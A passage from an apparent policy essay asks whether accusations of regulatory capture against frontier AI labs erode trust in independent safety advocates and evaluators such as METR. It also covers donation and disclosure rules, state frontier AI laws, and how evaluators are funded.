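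A survey experiment could measure how much suspicion of the labs spills over to independent advocates. Researchers would show three groups the same warning, attributed to a lab's chief executive in one group, a professor without ties to any lab in another, and a non-profit whose funder owns shares in a lab in the third. Half of each group would first read an article accusing the labs of regulatory capture. If the article made people less willing to believe the professor, the size of the drop would measure the spillover. Neither the advocates nor their accusers have pointed to an experiment like this.

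Ordinary opinion polls would help less. Public distrust of AI companies is weak evidence of distrust of METR or Bengio, and a single poll cannot show whether trust fell after an accusation. The most direct testimony would come from congressional staff who had stopped taking independent advocates' calls because they distrusted the labs. No staff member seems to have said so publicly, though they would have little reason to.

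California, New York and Illinois all enacted their frontier AI laws in 2025 and 2026, after two years or more of accusations. Illinois's law gave outsiders a formal role by requiring independent audits. Whatever damage the charge had done, it did not shut METR out of the US Senate. On 30 September 2026, about two weeks after Bass's post, METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony there on the attack on Hugging Face.

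These laws don't prove that little suspicion spilled over to independent advocates. Legislators might have passed stronger laws if they had trusted the advocates more, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 could have mattered more than anything the advocates said. The charge of regulatory capture may even have improved the laws. A sponsor who expects opponents to accuse her of helping big companies has a good reason to exempt small ones from the heavier duties, as all three states did.

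People may also distrust independent advocates because of party loyalty, industry campaigns, the disgrace of the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, or an honest belief that the danger is exaggerated. If trust did fall, researchers would need an experiment to separate these causes from suspicion of the labs.

Universities and civil society groups bring research to the public comments that Tran and colleagues studied. A loss of trust would matter partly because a regulator who dismissed these groups as fronts for the labs would lose much of that research.

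### What independence costs

METR has gradually become stricter about donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations from employees of frontier labs. This rule has probably become expensive, because Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 made many of the people most worried about AI much richer.

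Refusing money from the labs also makes it harder to hire. A non-profit can't offer shares, and the people best qualified to evaluate a lab's models are often the ones the lab would pay the most.

METR still accepts a great deal of free access to the labs' models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This is a kind of payment. An evaluator needs access to a model to test it, but METR could pay for its other use or publish what that use would have cost.

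Disclosure is easier, though its usefulness depends on the details. Epoch publishes the date and amount of each donation of $70,000 or more, while METR gives names without amounts. If METR published a list like Epoch's, readers could quickly settle the argument about Open Philanthropy. A full list can also help accusers, since anyone who believes Bass will see Epoch's $22.7 million grant as proof. But hiding a grant would be worse. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and Epoch had to apologise for not making this clear sooner.

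Independent advocates are most persuasive when they oppose a lab on something that matters to it. The listener discussed earlier thinks there is an even chance that a speaker is a proxy. If she thinks an independent has a 50 percent chance of publicly attacking a bill the lab favours, and a proxy only a 10 percent chance, then seeing the speaker attack the bill lowers her suspicion from 50 to 17 percent. His warning then raises her belief in the danger to 55 percent instead of 39.

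Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes how Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who had explained the August amendments to SB 1047, attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill in the autumn of 2026. Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. He also criticised Anthropic for dropping its promise to slow down unilaterally if it could not show that its models were safe. Amodei replied at length, listing decisions that had cost the company money, including its support for export controls and its delay in releasing Mythos.

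Others in the safety movement have been just as critical. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a post accusing Anthropic of trying to weaken SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, and of having a board and trust that do little to restrain it. Anthropic would dispute some of these allegations, but a movement it controlled would be unlikely to publish them on its own forum.

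Opposing a lab has risks. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* mentions reports that OpenAI had tried to pressure supporters of SB 53 with legal threats. A small non-profit may have to spend a large part of its budget answering a lawyer's letter that costs a lab almost nothing to send. Evaluators have more to lose, because a lab that dislikes their findings can decline to renew their access. Calvin could attack Anthropic's bill partly because he didn't need access to the company.

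Independent advocates can also answer the charge by supporting rules that spare small developers, as Calvin's organisation did when it sponsored SB 1047. By contrast, a critic quoted by Hot Air says that Anthropic's draft federal bill defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. If the draft had no revenue test to offset the lower threshold, the independent advocates did more than Anthropic to protect small companies.

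Advocates who accept an exemption give up some protection against dangerous models, partly to show that they are not working for the big companies. A lab that wanted a barrier to entry would lose something too, but an advocate with no shares in a lab gains only a better chance of being believed and of passing the bill.

The problem of who should pay evaluators remains. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC. If evaluators refuse money from the labs, from their employees and from any foundation that holds their shares, they will have few large donors left. Pooled funds can separate donors from evaluators, but they also make it harder for the public to see who the donors are. METR already has a small contract with the European AI Office and support from the British government. An American evaluator that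 turned to Washington would depend on the administration of a president who has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a hoax.
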